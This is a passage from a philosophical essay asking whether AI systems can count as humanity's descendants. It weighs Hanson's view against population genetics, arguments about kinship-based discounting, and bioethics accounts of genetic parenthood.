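One of Hanson's readers objected that very few evolutionary biologists would accept such a broad meaning of "descendant", and *Are AIs really our descendants?* adds that Hanson's scheme would include the gut bacteria a person excretes. The bacteria are a doubtful example, because they inherit their features from other bacteria and the person who carries them does little to make them resemble her. The general objection is stronger, but Hanson can reply that a broad category does no harm if how much we care depends on the ranking, just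 as gravity acts between all objects but is mostly too weak to matter.

If a pebble can be a descendant, as this reply allows, then being a descendant guarantees almost nothing, and the statement that AIs are literally our descendants does not support any conclusion about how to treat them. Any such conclusion has to rest on what AIs inherit, whom they harm and how much they need.

People who study the risks of AI have a different reason to want a definition. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses how to ensure that an apparently safe AI system does not create dangerous ones. One approach would have systems pass certain purposes, such as human survival, on to whatever they create. Another would design systems that create no descendants at all, which requires an adequate definition of "instantiating a descendant". The agenda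 leaves that definition to future work and warns that it could be too strict to use in practice or too loose to guarantee safety even in theory. Shkrob's 2026 framework does not supply one, because its user has to decide what counts as a descendant. It is also doubtful that one definition could serve both safety research and decisions about which successors to care about. A safety researcher has good reason to include a system's accidental products, because they may be dangerous, but these products need not give anyone a reason for special care.

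Membership could also depend on history rather than resemblance. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that a species is a historical individual, more like a single organism than like a class such as gold. Anything with the right atomic structure is gold, wherever it formed, but an animal belongs to a species only if it comes from the right lineage. A perfect lookalike that evolved independently would belong to another species. On this view, the members of D could never be human, however closely they resembled Ada.

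Hull's view does not make the machines in B human either, since a new species can descend from an old one without being part of it, as humans descend from earlier species but don't belong to them. Hanson's argument is unaffected, because he needs only the claim that B comes from humanity. But Hull was explaining what a species is, and we would need a further argument to show that Ada should care more about members of her own species, or about anything that descends from it.

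### From what selection favours to what Ada has reason to do

Even if selection favours people who indulge all their descendants, including machines, Ada may answer that this gives her no reason to do the same. Selection also favours people who have as many surviving children as they can, but she need not regret having had only one daughter. An "evolutionary mistake" is a choice that tends to leave fewer descendants, and she can make one knowingly and for good reasons.

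In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson observes that most people absorb the values of their local culture and mix them with a personality that comes from their genes. Many of the influences that shape a person are accidents, such as which teachers she had. Hanson asks which of these influences she now embraces and which she rejects as random errors. At one extreme, she could endorse all of them. At the other, she could see herself as primarily the result of natural selection, both genetic and cultural. Her core value would then be to keep winning that competition, and she would treat everything about herself that does not help her descendants win as an error.

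This makes Ada's answer harder to defend. If she dismisses the aim of leaving descendants because selection produced it, she has to explain why her other values are better justified, since they also came from genes and culture. Learning the evolutionary history of her love for her daughter would not make her love her daughter less. So a value's origin in selection does not discredit it, but that is no reason to adopt the aim of winning. Sex evolved because it spreads genes, yet people who use contraception value it for other reasons, so something that began as a means to reproduction can become an end in itself for a person.

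Identifying with selection alone also leaves Ada with less to pass on that is distinctively hers, since she discards the rest of herself as error. If only the tendency to spread remains, she shares it with any lineage that spreads well, including the one in D.

One can accept much of Hanson's picture and still be more selective about which machines count as descendants. Evolved concern for offspring is itself selective. Mothers are choosy about who fathers their children, and fathers often care whether the children they support are really theirs. By analogy, Ada could care how much of her culture a machine embodies and whose values make up the rest. If the company gave B whatever values were easiest to implement, she could deny that B was her descendant in any important sense. If it gave B the values of influential people in her own culture, she might be glad that something of that culture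 would continue but still worry that B had too many of their values and too few of hers. On this view, being a descendant is a matter of degree, and Hanson's description of AIs as simply "our descendants" obscures the most important question, which is whose descendants they are and to what degree.

Another of Hanson's readers doubted that people give moral weight to descendants merely as descendants. The reader thought people are attached to particular people they know, and to humanity in general because its members share traits such as the capacity for human-like experience. If that is right, Hanson is asking people to adopt a new concern rather than extend one they already have to a new case, and evolutionary theory cannot show that they should adopt it.

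### What lasts through a hundred redesigns

Hanson's case centres on inheritance, but his definition compares each thing with what it causes and does not settle how much the last member of a long lineage must resemble the first. Even if each redesign of B preserves 99 per cent of the previous version, only about 37 per cent of the original remains after a hundred redesigns. Moravec wrote that a world of self-improving machines would be as different from the living world as the living world is from the lifeless chemistry before it. Life came from that chemistry, and a machine lineage could likewise come from Ada yet carry on nothing that she values.

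Hanson can reply that human descendants have always changed their values too, even when their ancestors disapproved, as he points out in *AI is Acceleration*. Ada would not disown a great-grandchild for unfamiliar opinions. But human descendants also inherit a human body and nervous system, so each generation feels hunger, fear and affection, whatever their parents teach them. One of Hanson's readers complained that AIs are a poor way of spreading creatures like ourselves because they don't have brains or bodies that work like ours. The machines in B have no such common core unless somebody builds one in and keeps it there.

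A feature of Ada's culture might last because it is useful. Markets and scientific inquiry could help almost any advanced civilisation, so each version of B might have reason to keep them. But the civilisation in D might well have developed them for the same reason, in which case their presence in B would owe little to Ada's culture in the long run. Features that are not useful, such as a particular sense of humour, would last only by luck or if somebody protected them. Protecting them requires some control over later versions, but the subtitle of Hanson's article in Quillette urges people to let their artificial descendants "choose what they will become".

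Hanson may be content for AIs to drop most of what they inherit. If so, the inheritance cannot explain why distant versions deserve indulgence, and descent alone has to be the reason. The blog post *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) suggests that superintelligent AI might be humanity, or at least preserve much of what is worth preserving in it, and calls such AI "our worthy descendants". This is a higher standard than Hanson's, because a lineage could meet his definition of descent at every step and still preserve too little of humanity to be worthy in this sense.

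### Ada's share in a lineage that others built

Hanson tells his reader that AIs "will pass on your genes, and are your descendants". But the features he lists, including awe, love, art, markets and law, are shared by humanity as a whole, and B would have inherited all of them even if Ada had never lived. Someone who agrees that B descends from human culture can therefore still doubt that it descends from Ada to any significant degree.

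A rough calculation shows how small her part may be. Suppose that the company trained the first version on the work of ten million authors, including Ada, that they all contributed equally, and that everything the machine inherited came from them. Her share is

1/10,000,000 = 10⁻⁷.

In the earlier illustration, where a stranger counts as 1, a child received a top-up of 9. Ada's daughter has half her DNA from Ada, so if the top-up is proportional to the share inherited, a share of *s* gives a top-up of 18*s*. For a member of the first version of B, this is

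18 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0000018,

which is about a tenth of what the same illustration gave a descendant twenty generations on. If a hundred redesigns then preserve 37 per cent of her contribution, the top-up falls to about 0.0000007.

Large numbers do not make up for this. If B had a trillion members and each had the larger top-up, the top-ups would together be worth as much as 1.8 million strangers, but the members would already count as much as a trillion strangers without them. If Ada had to choose between giving the same benefit to each member of B or to each member of an unrelated population, she should choose the unrelated population if it was larger by more than 1.8 million, a difference of less than two parts in a million. Her partial reason would affect her choice only when the two options were otherwise almost exactly equal.

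Real shares would be unequal, because the engineers who chose the training methods and decided which behaviour to reward probably shaped B far more than any single author did. Hanson notes in *AI is Acceleration* that people have long had to divide credit between "the inspired and the inspiring", and he thinks AI raises the same problem again. That seems right, but most people get very little credit however it is divided.

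Equal shares may even overstate Ada's influence. B would probably have been almost the same if the company had left out her essays, because other people wrote similar things. But B would not exist if the company had left out the work of all ten million authors. Together, the authors might therefore have a reason that none of them has alone, like the two parents in Mogensen's case.

Someone could instead treat ancestry as all-or-nothing rather than dividing it into shares. Ada is fully a parent to her daughter, and her reason to care about her isn't halved because the daughter also has a father. If cultural descent works in the same way, Ada is fully an ancestor of B, however many other ancestors it has. But then almost everyone else is fully an ancestor of B too, including the people who taught the ten million authors, and Ada is also an ancestor of every other machine lineage whose makers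 used the same texts. Her ancestry would give her no reason to prefer B to any of these other lineages, just as ancestry gave Parfit's fusing beings no reason to prefer one successor to another.

A mother and a father each count in full because each plays a distinctive part in creating or raising the child, not because there are only two of them. An author among ten million plays no such part. It seems a reasonable compromise to count people in full if they played a distinctive part, and by shares if they only added to a common pool. The people who designed and trained B would then come closest to being its parents, and Ada's share would be too small to affect any choice she is likely to face.

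Hanson might object that this undervalues culture. If a single family, with its own language and religion, became the ancestors of all future people, something of its neighbours' culture would survive in its descendants, because the family would have learned a great deal from them. Some of the neighbours might take comfort in this, but few would regard the family's great-grandchildren as their own. If a few companies build a lineage of machines, most of humanity is in much the same position as the neighbours.

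The merger in C can reduce Ada's share of what the successor inherits. If the rival lineage took nothing from her and supplies half of the inheritance, her share falls from one part in ten million to one in twenty million. If the makers of both lineages used her essays to the same extent, her share need not fall, and the merger resembles a marriage between two of her distant descendants. On the membership view, the merger changes nothing in either case, because she is still among the successor's ancestors. In D she has neither a share nor membership, because nothing she did helped bring about that civilisation.

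## What population genetics says about distant descendants

Ada's share in a machine that learned from ten million authors seems too small to matter. But ordinary human descent dilutes her contribution just as far. Her daughter got half her DNA from Ada. A grandchild gets a quarter on average, and the expected share halves again with each generation. Through a single line of descent, a descendant *n* generations on therefore has an expected share of

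(1/2)ⁿ.

After ten generations, an ancestor's expected share of a descendant's genome is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. After 23 generations, or some six hundred years, it is about one part in eight million, close to Ada's share in the first version of B. If so small a share means that B is not Ada's descendant, then those distant descendants are not hers either, unless something other than the share makes them so.

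### Why many descendants inherit no DNA at all

The average is misleading because DNA passes down in large blocks. In *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?* (2017), the geneticist Graham Coop compares chromosomes to books. Leaving aside the sex chromosomes, a person has two copies of each of 22 chromosomes, one from each parent, but passes on only one copy of each to a child. For each chromosome, an egg from Ada's daughter may contain the whole copy she got from Ada, the whole copy she got from her father, or a mosaic, with pages 1 to 253 from one and pages 254 to 600 from the other. Each egg or sperm involves only about 33 of these switching points, called crossovers, so the blocks stay large and there are too few for every distant ancestor to contribute one. Eventually a descendant gets one block from Ada or none.

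In one of Coop's examples, a man six generations back along a line of fathers passed on just two pieces of his 22 pairs of non-sex chromosomes, one at the tip of chromosome 13 and one on chromosome 5. Both pieces came from his mother, so his father, seven generations back, contributed nothing to the descendant's non-sex chromosomes, although he is as much an ancestor as anyone else in the tree.

Coop gives a formula for the chance of this in *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013). Go back *k* generations from any person. The chromosomes that came from one parent now consist of about 22 + 33(*k* − 1) blocks, because there were 22 chromosomes to begin with and each further generation adds about 33 cuts. On that parent's side there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ ancestors in that generation, provided that nobody appears twice. The average number of blocks from any one of them is

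λ = (22 + 33(*k* − 1)) / 2ᵏ⁻¹.

If the blocks fall among the ancestors roughly at random, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, and the chance of getting none is e^(−λ). For ten generations,

λ = (22 + 33 × 9)/512 = 319/512 ≈ 0.62, and e^(−0.62) ≈ 0.54.

The same calculation applies to Ada's descendants. A descendant ten generations later, connected to her by one line, is slightly more likely than not to inherit none of her DNA. Those who inherit some get about 0.2 per cent of their DNA from her, twice the average for all such descendants, because the others get none.

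| Generations | Average blocks from one ancestor | Chance of inheriting none | Ancestors in that generation | Expected number who contributed DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.4 | 3% | 128 | 124 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 33% | 512 | 345 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 54% | 1,024 | 475 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 83% | 4,096 | 702 |
| 14 | 0.055 | 95% | 16,384 | 878 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 99.9% | 1,048,576 | 1,297 |

These results fit Coop's own figures fairly well. In *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (2013), he counts 286 blocks for 256 ancestors on one side at nine generations, which matches the formula's 1.1 blocks per ancestor. For twelve generations, he tells a reader that there are about 700 genetic ancestors and that the chance of inheriting something from a given ancestor is 82 per cent. But 700 out of 4,096 is only 17 per cent, so 82 per cent must be the chance of inheriting nothing. At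 fourteen generations he gives about 950 genetic ancestors, a little above the formula. A set of slides, *Who your genes come from*, gives slightly more blocks, with 574 at eight generations where Coop's formula gives 506 for both parents together. Continuing the slides' count to ten generations lowers the chance of inheriting nothing to 50 per cent, so the estimate should be no more precise than "about half".

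"Nothing" here means no large block of DNA. Cells also copy stretches of a few hundred letters from one chromosome to its partner. Fourteen generations back, this copying adds about 7,000 genetic ancestors, but Coop calculates that together they account for less than 1/5,000 of a person's genome. Ada's mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes that only mothers pass on, can also survive, but only along an unbroken line of women.

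Ten generations on, one of two sisters might have a single block of Ada's genome and the other none. A strict genetic criterion would give Ada a reason to care about the first as her own and no such reason to care about the second, which is hard to believe. Coop has met people who do not bother to trace their family tree past eight generations because many of the people further back "aren't my ancestors". He replies that anyone in the tree is an ancestor. A woman ten generations back shaped the son she raised, and through him later members of the family, whether or not any of her genome reached the present. He adds that even if he had inherited a piece, it would mean little for how much he resembled her.

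If the two sisters are equally Ada's descendants, that is because of their genealogy, not their DNA. But a person's genealogical descendants soon include far more people than anyone would think of as family.

### When everyone shares the same ancestors

A person has two parents and four grandparents, and thirty generations back their family tree has more than a billion places. Fewer people than that were alive, so the same people must fill many places. In *Our vast, shared family tree* (2017), Coop simulates a population of 100,000. The first repetition appears nine generations back, where one person has 508 different ancestors instead of 512. Fifteen generations back, that person has fewer than 25,000 different ancestors instead of nearly 33,000. Different people's trees overlap for the same reason.

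The statistician Joseph Chang worked out how quickly this happens in *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals* (1999). His model has a constant population of *N* people and separate generations, and each person's two parents are a random draw from the generation before. Nobody prefers a partner from the same village, class or continent. Chang proved two results for large populations:

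- The most recent person who is an ancestor of everyone alive lived about log₂ *N* generations ago.
- About 1.77 log₂ *N* generations ago, everyone was either an ancestor of everyone now alive or an ancestor of no one now alive.

For a population of one million, log₂ *N* is about 20, so these points lie about 20 and 35 generations back. The first result is intuitive because a person's family tree has 2ᵏ places *k* generations back, which equals the population size *N* when *k* = log₂ *N*.

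The second takes longer because some lines get off to a slow start. In a constant population people have two children on average, and in Chang's model the number varies at random around that average. Let *q* be the chance that a person's line eventually dies out. It dies out only if the line of every child does, which gives

*q* = e^(−2(1 − *q*)), so *q* ≈ 0.20.

About 80 per cent of people therefore become ancestors of everyone, the same figure Coop reports from work by the physicists Derrida, Manrubia and Zanette. A few lines survive for a long time without spreading, for instance because they have only one child in each generation. The chance of staying in this state is multiplied by about 2*q*, or 0.41, each generation. Among *N* people, no such line is left after about 0.77 log₂ *N* generations, on top of the log₂ *N* generations that a line takes to spread.

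The same reasoning applies to the future. In *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the anthropologist John Hawks calculates that if the population stays at eight billion for 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, at least one person now alive will be an ancestor of the whole species. Chang's second result implies that after about 58 generations, each person now alive will be an ancestor of either everyone then living or no one. Ada has about an 80 per cent chance of being an ancestor of everyone if her daughter remains her only child, and a 96 per cent chance if she has a second.

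### Adding geography to the model

Real people do not choose partners at random from the whole world. In *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004) therefore built models in which people mostly have children within their own group and only a few move elsewhere. Hawks describes the most detailed model as a map of continents divided into many small regions, with limited migration between them. Adding geography more than tripled the estimated time to the most recent common ancestor, but only to about 3,400 years. A few migrants are enough to keep the time this short, because when a migrant has children in a new place, the migrant's ancestors become ancestors of everyone there within some tens of generations.

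The models' weak point is their migration rates. Humphrys Family Tree, a genealogy site, quotes the modellers' warning that nobody can date the common ancestor "with great precision". They also assumed that no large group had been completely isolated for long. Hawks considers Tasmania the strongest case against this assumption, since there is no evidence that anyone crossed the strait to Australia between about 12,000 years ago and the arrival of European ships. But colonisation killed so many Aboriginal Tasmanians that within a century all their remaining descendants also had British or other ancestors. Hawks thinks the models' migration rates were probably too low, because later studies of ancient and modern DNA have found much more mixing between continents than geneticists knew about in 2004. The exact date matters little for Ada. Travel is far easier now than it was for most of those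 3,400 years, so her descendants should spread faster than the models suggest, unless groups of people become isolated from one another, for example by settling distant planets.

At this scale, being descended from someone does not imply having inherited any of their DNA. Hawks notes that most living people have probably inherited no DNA from their most recent common ancestor. One of Coop's readers quotes a more extreme case from Richard Dawkins, in which a person becomes an ancestor of the entire population but none of their genes survive in it.

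Merger happens in every generation of candidate A, as well as in candidate C, because every child merges two lineages. If merging with an unrelated line stopped a successor from being Ada's own, her grandchildren would not be her own either. C may still be worse for her because of what members of the rival lineage want, but the merger itself does not make it worse.

The merging also removes most of the partiality from concern for distant descendants, which puts Ada in the same position as Parfit's fusing beings. If she wants things to go well for her descendants sixty generations from now, she wants things to go well for everybody alive then, and the same is true of almost anyone else who has children. People who live near Ada's home in the far future will probably still have more lines leading back to her than people elsewhere. Similarly, Coop is a descendant of nearly everyone who lived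 in Europe a thousand years ago and left descendants, but most of the lines in his tree lead to people in Britain and western Europe. The extra lines could give Ada a slightly stronger reason to care about the people near her home, but her share in each of them will be so small that the difference can hardly matter.

### Providing for descendants one shares with others

In *For the Common Good* (1989), the economist Herman Daly and the theologian John Cobb argued that, because of this merging, provision for the future becomes more like a public good the further ahead one looks. A public good benefits many people whether or not they have paid for it. Ada's great-great-grandchild will have sixteen great-great-grandparents, and she does not know who most of the other fifteen are. In later generations, she will share each descendant with even more people.

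Suppose a pound spent today on protecting farmland will help one particular person ten generations from now, and each of that person's 1,024 ancestors in Ada's generation thinks this is worth a penny. Together they value it at £10.24, far more than it costs, but none of them would pay the pound alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. They cannot agree to share the cost, because no one knows who they are. A community can solve the problem by making everyone contribute, as it does for street lighting.

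Ada could instead leave money to her daughter and trust each generation to pass it on, but any heir could spend it, and a bequest cannot buy a stable climate for one family. Daly and Cobb's argument is convincing for goods that benefit everyone or no one. It shows that purely partial concern can support the same policies as impartial concern, but not that people have much partial concern for the distant future.

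*Is Everything Neutral?* (1988), by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell, gives a reason to doubt the standard economic model of a dynasty, in which parents care about their children's welfare, the children care about their own children's, and so on. Economists had used the model to argue that government borrowing changes nothing, because parents who see that their children will have to repay the debt leave them more. Bernheim and Bagwell added marriage between families. Suppose Ada and her son-in-law's parents both give money to the young couple. If the government takes £100 from Ada and gives it to the other parents, Ada gives the couple £100 less, the other parents give them £100 more, and everyone ends up with what they had before. The other parents may also have a child who has married into a third family, which links Ada to that family too. In the model, once such links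 connect the whole population, redistribution has no effect, and neither do prices or taxes that normally discourage work.

Because none of this is true, Bernheim and Bagwell concluded that the real world is not even approximately dynastic. People do not give gifts along every family link, or adjust their gifts to offset every transfer to a relative by marriage. Although the result describes how people behave rather than what reasons they have, it counts against the idea that parents' love for their children, passed down from one generation to the next, already amounts to effective concern for all of posterity.

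### Does fading relatedness justify discounting the future?

Fading relatedness has also served as an argument for giving later generations less weight in public policy. Economists who compare present costs with future benefits use a discount rate, the minimum return that an investment must earn to be worth the consumption people give up for it. The standard formula, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is

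*r* = *δ* + *ηg*,

where *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *η* measures aversion to inequality between people at different times, and *δ* is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of people's welfare simply because it comes later. Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent a year is a value for *δ*. The economist Nicholas Stern set *δ* at 0.1 per cent, to allow only for the risk that humanity dies out. If *η* is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Nordhaus's choice justifies spending about £1,000 today to prevent £1 million of damage in two hundred years. Stern's justifies spending nearly £16,000.

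Most philosophers think *δ* should be zero apart from such risks, because the date of someone's birth is no reason to care less about them. Mogensen replies that the reason could be more distant kinship rather than a later birth. If each generation has weaker ties to those now living, "discounting for kinship" would look roughly like a positive *δ*, but the rate could not be constant, since only the top-up for relatives fades. In the earlier illustration, a child counts for ten strangers and the top-up halves each generation. With 25 years to a generation, the rate is then about 2.4 per cent a year between children and grandchildren, but less than 0.04 per cent between the tenth and eleventh generations.

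Mogensen himself raises two difficulties with discounting for kinship. First, it applies only to one's own descendants. Suppose a citizen of a rich country must choose between cutting emissions, which will help people in poor countries a century from now, and helping poor people in those countries today. Both groups are strangers to her, so kinship gives her no reason to discount the welfare of the later group. Second, because everyone has different relatives, there is no single rate for a government or an international body to use.

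His solution is to consider the reasons of everyone now alive jointly, like those of the two parents whose children are drowning. No future human being is a stranger to humanity as a whole. The next generation consists of our children, and each later generation is more distant from us. Chang's model supports part of this even for individuals, since almost everyone with children will eventually be an ancestor of everyone then alive. But that takes far longer than the century or two that matters most for climate policy. Someone who has two children, and whose descendants each have two, will have only 256 descendants in the eighth generation, so the argument has to rely on the joint reasons of everyone now alive.

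Whether joint concern fades in the way Mogensen supposes depends on how it arises from individual concern. Take a person ten generations ahead with 1,024 different ancestors alive today. On the illustrative weights, each of these ancestors has a top-up of 9/512, or about 0.018. Added together, the top-ups come to

1,024 × 9/512 = 18,

exactly what two parents together have for their child. The same is true for every other generation, because the number of ancestors doubles whenever the top-up halves. If humanity's concern for a future person is simply the sum of such individual concerns, it does not fade at all. It fades only if the top-up falls by more than half in each generation, and if the top-up falls more slowly than that, joint concern grows.

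Mogensen can deny that a group's joint reason is the sum of its members' individual reasons. He points out that a parent's reason does not automatically pass to every group the parent belongs to, because the group is not the child's parent, and he leaves open how individual and joint reasons are connected. That position is reasonable, but it leaves the argument for joint discounting missing a step. Each of us is less closely related to later generations, but more of us are related to each of their members, so the weaker individual relations are not enough to show that our joint reasons are weaker.

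The economist Maya Eden reaches a similar result by a different route in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting* (2024). Let *β* be the weight that parents give to their children's consumption, and *ρ* the rate at which society discounts later generations' overall welfare. If we count only parents and children, the children's consumption has weight *β* + 1/(1 + *ρ*) relative to the parents', so parental love makes the future more important. But the parents had parents too, who cared about them. Once we include the grandparents' concern, the relative weight is

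(*β* + 1/(1 + *ρ*)) / (1 + (1 + *ρ*)*β*) = 1/(1 + *ρ*),

and *β* has disappeared. With steady population growth, each generation is loved as much as the next. Eden finds that the effect is still negligible with realistic changes in population growth. Her result requires society to go on counting the wishes of people who have died, which many would reject, and it concerns people's altruistic preferences, whereas Mogensen is concerned with their moral reasons. But it exposes the same weakness, since later people have relatives who care about them just as we do.

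Even if discounting for kinship survives these objections, it does little to protect the present generation from heavy demands. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that without pure time preference, the present generation might have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable. A constant rate of pure time preference (*δ*) of 1.5 per cent avoids this problem by reducing a person's weight to about one three-millionth after a thousand years. Mogensen thinks that discounting for kinship should never reduce a person's weight below about 1/500. A thousand future generations of our size would then together still count twice as much as ours. He accepts that we may have to make very great sacrifices, although faster technical progress or a stronger aversion to inequality could reduce them.

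He also asks whether people are required to discount for kinship or only permitted to. They need not put themselves ahead of their descendants, because people are generally free to give up more than others gain, and nobody is surprised when parents do this for a child. Choosing between descendants is different, and Mogensen compares it to choosing between buying a child an expensive present and buying a cheap one so that the difference can go to children in extreme poverty. Common sense permits either, even though buying the expensive present gives the parent's own child hundreds or thousands of times the weight of the others. But a parent who gave their own child no extra weight would be open to criticism. He concludes that some partiality towards closer relatives is required, but much less than is permitted.

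If so, kinship cannot determine which discount rate a government should use. It sets only a lower and an upper limit, and two governments with the same ties to the future could choose very different rates within those limits without either making a moral mistake. Ada may likewise give a descendant in the twentieth generation almost as much weight as a grandchild, as long as she keeps some preference for the grandchild.

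## Cases from human reproduction: donors, adoption and edited embryos

A chain of parents and children links Ada to her distant descendants, so who counts as her descendant depends on who counts as a parent. Medicine has made the idea of a parent harder to apply. A child may get half its DNA from one woman, grow in the womb of a second and be raised by a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* separates biological, social, legal and moral senses of "parent". Ada is her daughter's parent in every sense, but in many families different people are the parents in different senses.

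### What makes someone a genetic parent

In *Gamete derivation from stem cells* (2014), the bioethicist Heidi Mertes considered two accounts of genetic parenthood. On the resemblance account, a person is a child's genetic parent if the two share half their DNA. On the inheritance account, a person is a child's genetic parent if the child's genes come directly from that person's. Mertes found counterexamples to both and concluded that there is no fixed scientific criterion everyone can agree on.

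The resemblance account cannot be right as it stands, because any two people share about 99.9 per cent of their DNA. Douglas and Devolder (2018) point out in *A conception of genetic parenthood* that one could repair this by raising the required share to, say, 99.95 per cent. But Ada would then be the genetic parent of her mother, who resembles her as closely as her daughter does, and perhaps of her siblings.

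Identical twins are an even clearer problem. Suppose Ada has a daughter, and her identical twin, Beth, has a son. The half of his DNA that came from Beth also matches Ada's, so he is genetically as close to Ada as her daughter is. A standard maternity test could not show which sister is his mother, and a biologist measuring how well Ada's genes were spreading would count him the same as her own child. If Ada cared about her descendants only as carriers of her genes, she should care about her nephew and her daughter equally, but hardly anyone in her position does.

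In *Orphaned at conception*, Sparrow (2010) discusses this objection, which Mertes and Pennings had raised earlier. He thinks that when resemblance and causal history would identify different people as the genetic parents, as in cloning, we should go by resemblance. He replies that we should separate the question of who a child's genetic parents are from the questions of who caused it to exist and whom we would recognise as its parent. This is consistent, but it makes genetic parenthood much less important. If Beth's son can be Ada's genetic child and still be only her nephew, then genetic parenthood is not what makes a child one's own.

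Suppose Ada is infertile, Beth gives her an egg, and Ada carries and raises the resulting girl. Ada has every reason to regard this girl as her own. But if Beth had carried and raised the girl instead, the girl's DNA would have been the same and Ada would have been her aunt.

A stranger's genome could also match half of Ada's by coincidence, though this is so unlikely that it will never happen. That is why laboratories testing for parenthood can treat a close match as excellent evidence of descent. But if a match did arise by chance, the evidence would be misleading, and Ada would have no more reason to care about this stranger than about anyone else. The same seems true of the civilisation in D if its members happened to have DNA like hers.

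A synthetic genome is harder to judge. If a laboratory copied Ada's sequence from a computer file and used it to build half of an embryo's DNA, no molecule would pass from her to the child, but the sequence would still come from her. Douglas and Devolder imagine a sperm cell that only has to touch an egg, which then builds its own copy of the sperm's sequence. They think the man who produced the sperm would still be the child's genetic father. If they are right, inheritance requires a causal link that carries information, but it doesn't require any physical material to be transferred. The machines in B could therefore inherit something other than genes from Ada through her texts.

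### Repairing the inheritance account

Mertes tested the inheritance account on three cases. In the first, a couple becomes infertile and clones their existing child. The clone's genes come directly from that child, but it seems more natural to regard the couple as the clone's genetic parents. In the second, the couple clones the husband instead, and the clone seems more like his twin than his child. In the third, doctors replace the faulty mitochondria in a woman's egg with a donor's. The donor supplies only about 0.1 per cent of the child's DNA, and calling her a parent is implausible in many circumstances.

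Douglas and Devolder first consider requiring that the genes pass through an egg or a sperm. But if doctors could build an embryo's genome from the body cells of two people, each supplying half, those two would surely be its genetic parents. They therefore look at how much DNA someone passes on, and arrive at this definition. P is C's genetic parent if and only if:

- C derived a proportion X of his or her genes from P, and
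- those genes did not come through another individual from whom C derived a proportion Y.

They suggest a range of 20 to 80 per cent for X. The range for Y must exclude cloning, in which C derives virtually everything from one individual. If a couple's child is cloned, that child does not come between the clone and the couple, because the clone got too much from the child. The comparison of the accounts below uses 20 to 80 per cent for both proportions.

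| Is Ada the genetic parent of... | Resemblance (about half) | Direct inheritance | Douglas and Devolder |
|---|---|---|---|
| her daughter? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| her daughter's child? | No | No | No |
| her identical twin's child? | Yes | No | No |
| a stranger who matches half her genome by chance? | Yes | No | No |
| her own clone? | No | Yes | No, her parents are |
| a child with only her mitochondria? | No | Yes | No |

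The last column fits common usage well but does not explain why genetic parenthood should matter, as Douglas and Devolder acknowledge. Perhaps it matters that someone got some of their genes from you, and perhaps a larger share matters more, but it is hard to see why it should matter morally that the share lies between two thresholds. An earlier paper, *Are you my mommy?* (2001), examined three arguments for basing parenthood on the derivation of genes, appealing to property, causation and parity, and concluded that none succeeds.

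The definition also has its own counterexample. In *Genetic parenthood and causation*, Palacios-González (2019) imagines a fertility doctor, Charles, who creates an embryo from a couple's egg and sperm and, four days later, edits a tenth of his own genes into it. If a tenth is enough, Charles becomes a genetic parent of an embryo that already existed. He could even become a genetic parent of a one-year-old baby in the same way, which is absurd. A threshold of 20 per cent would exclude Charles in this case, but he would still qualify if he edited in a quarter of his genes.

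Palacios-González concludes that a genetic parent must also be one of the causes of the child's coming into existence. If so, shared or inherited DNA is not enough to make someone a genetic parent.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

All these definitions assume that people's DNA reaches their children through at most a few intermediate steps. In vitro gametogenesis could change that. Scientists begin with pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. They can take these from an embryo or make them by reprogramming an adult's skin cells. Chemical signals turn the stem cells into early germ cells, the precursors of eggs and sperm. The germ cells must then halve their number of chromosomes and mature, which requires support from cells like those of an ovary or testis.

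According to the 2025 review *Artificial Gametogenesis and In Vitro Spermatogenesis*, germ cells made from mouse stem cells and transplanted into testes produced sperm that fathered offspring in 2011, and in 2016 scientists first made mouse eggs entirely in a dish. In 2026, *Female Reproductive System Assembloids in Health and Disease* described human germ cells that had begun to divide in the right way and, in some experiments, cells that looked like eggs and had an egg's outer coat. But nobody had yet made a functional human egg or sperm from stem cells. Another 2026 review, *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species*, reports that the mouse is still the only species whose sperm have been grown entirely in a dish past the spermatid stage, at which the cells cannot yet swim.

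*Biological Parenthood in Relation to Future Artificial Reproductive Technologies* observes that eggs or sperm made from an adult's own cells would raise relatively few questions about who the genetic parents were. The question is harder when the cells come from an embryo.

### Embryos bred from embryos

Once scientists can make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they can combine these to create another embryo, take stem cells from that one and begin again. Murphy (2013), in *Genetic generations*, describes this laboratory cycle as indefinite. Sparrow (2013), in *In vitro eugenics*, estimates that each round might take four to six months. Making sperm might take 35 to 70 days, and eggs perhaps longer. The embryo would need a week to develop before it yields stem cells, and growing enough of those would take at least another 28 days. A ten-year programme could produce twenty to thirty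 generations, which would take 500 to 750 years of ordinary human reproduction at 25 years per generation. Researchers could select the embryos with the most desirable genes in each round, as breeders do with animals.

This is a biological version of serial redesign. As with the machine lineage in B, the designers need not be related to its members, many generations would pass without any member living an independent life, and small errors could accumulate. Sparrow worries in particular that faults in the chemical marks that control how genes work might build up until the process failed or became too dangerous to use.

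Sparrow argues that a child whose egg and sperm both came from embryos would have no genetic parents, because he thinks a parent must be a person, living or dead. An embryo has no biography that could help the child understand its own life, and nobody can ask an embryo to take responsibility for the child. The people who supplied the eggs and sperm for the first embryos would be the child's genetic grandparents. After further rounds of making embryos this way, no living person would have any meaningful genetic relation to the resulting embryos.

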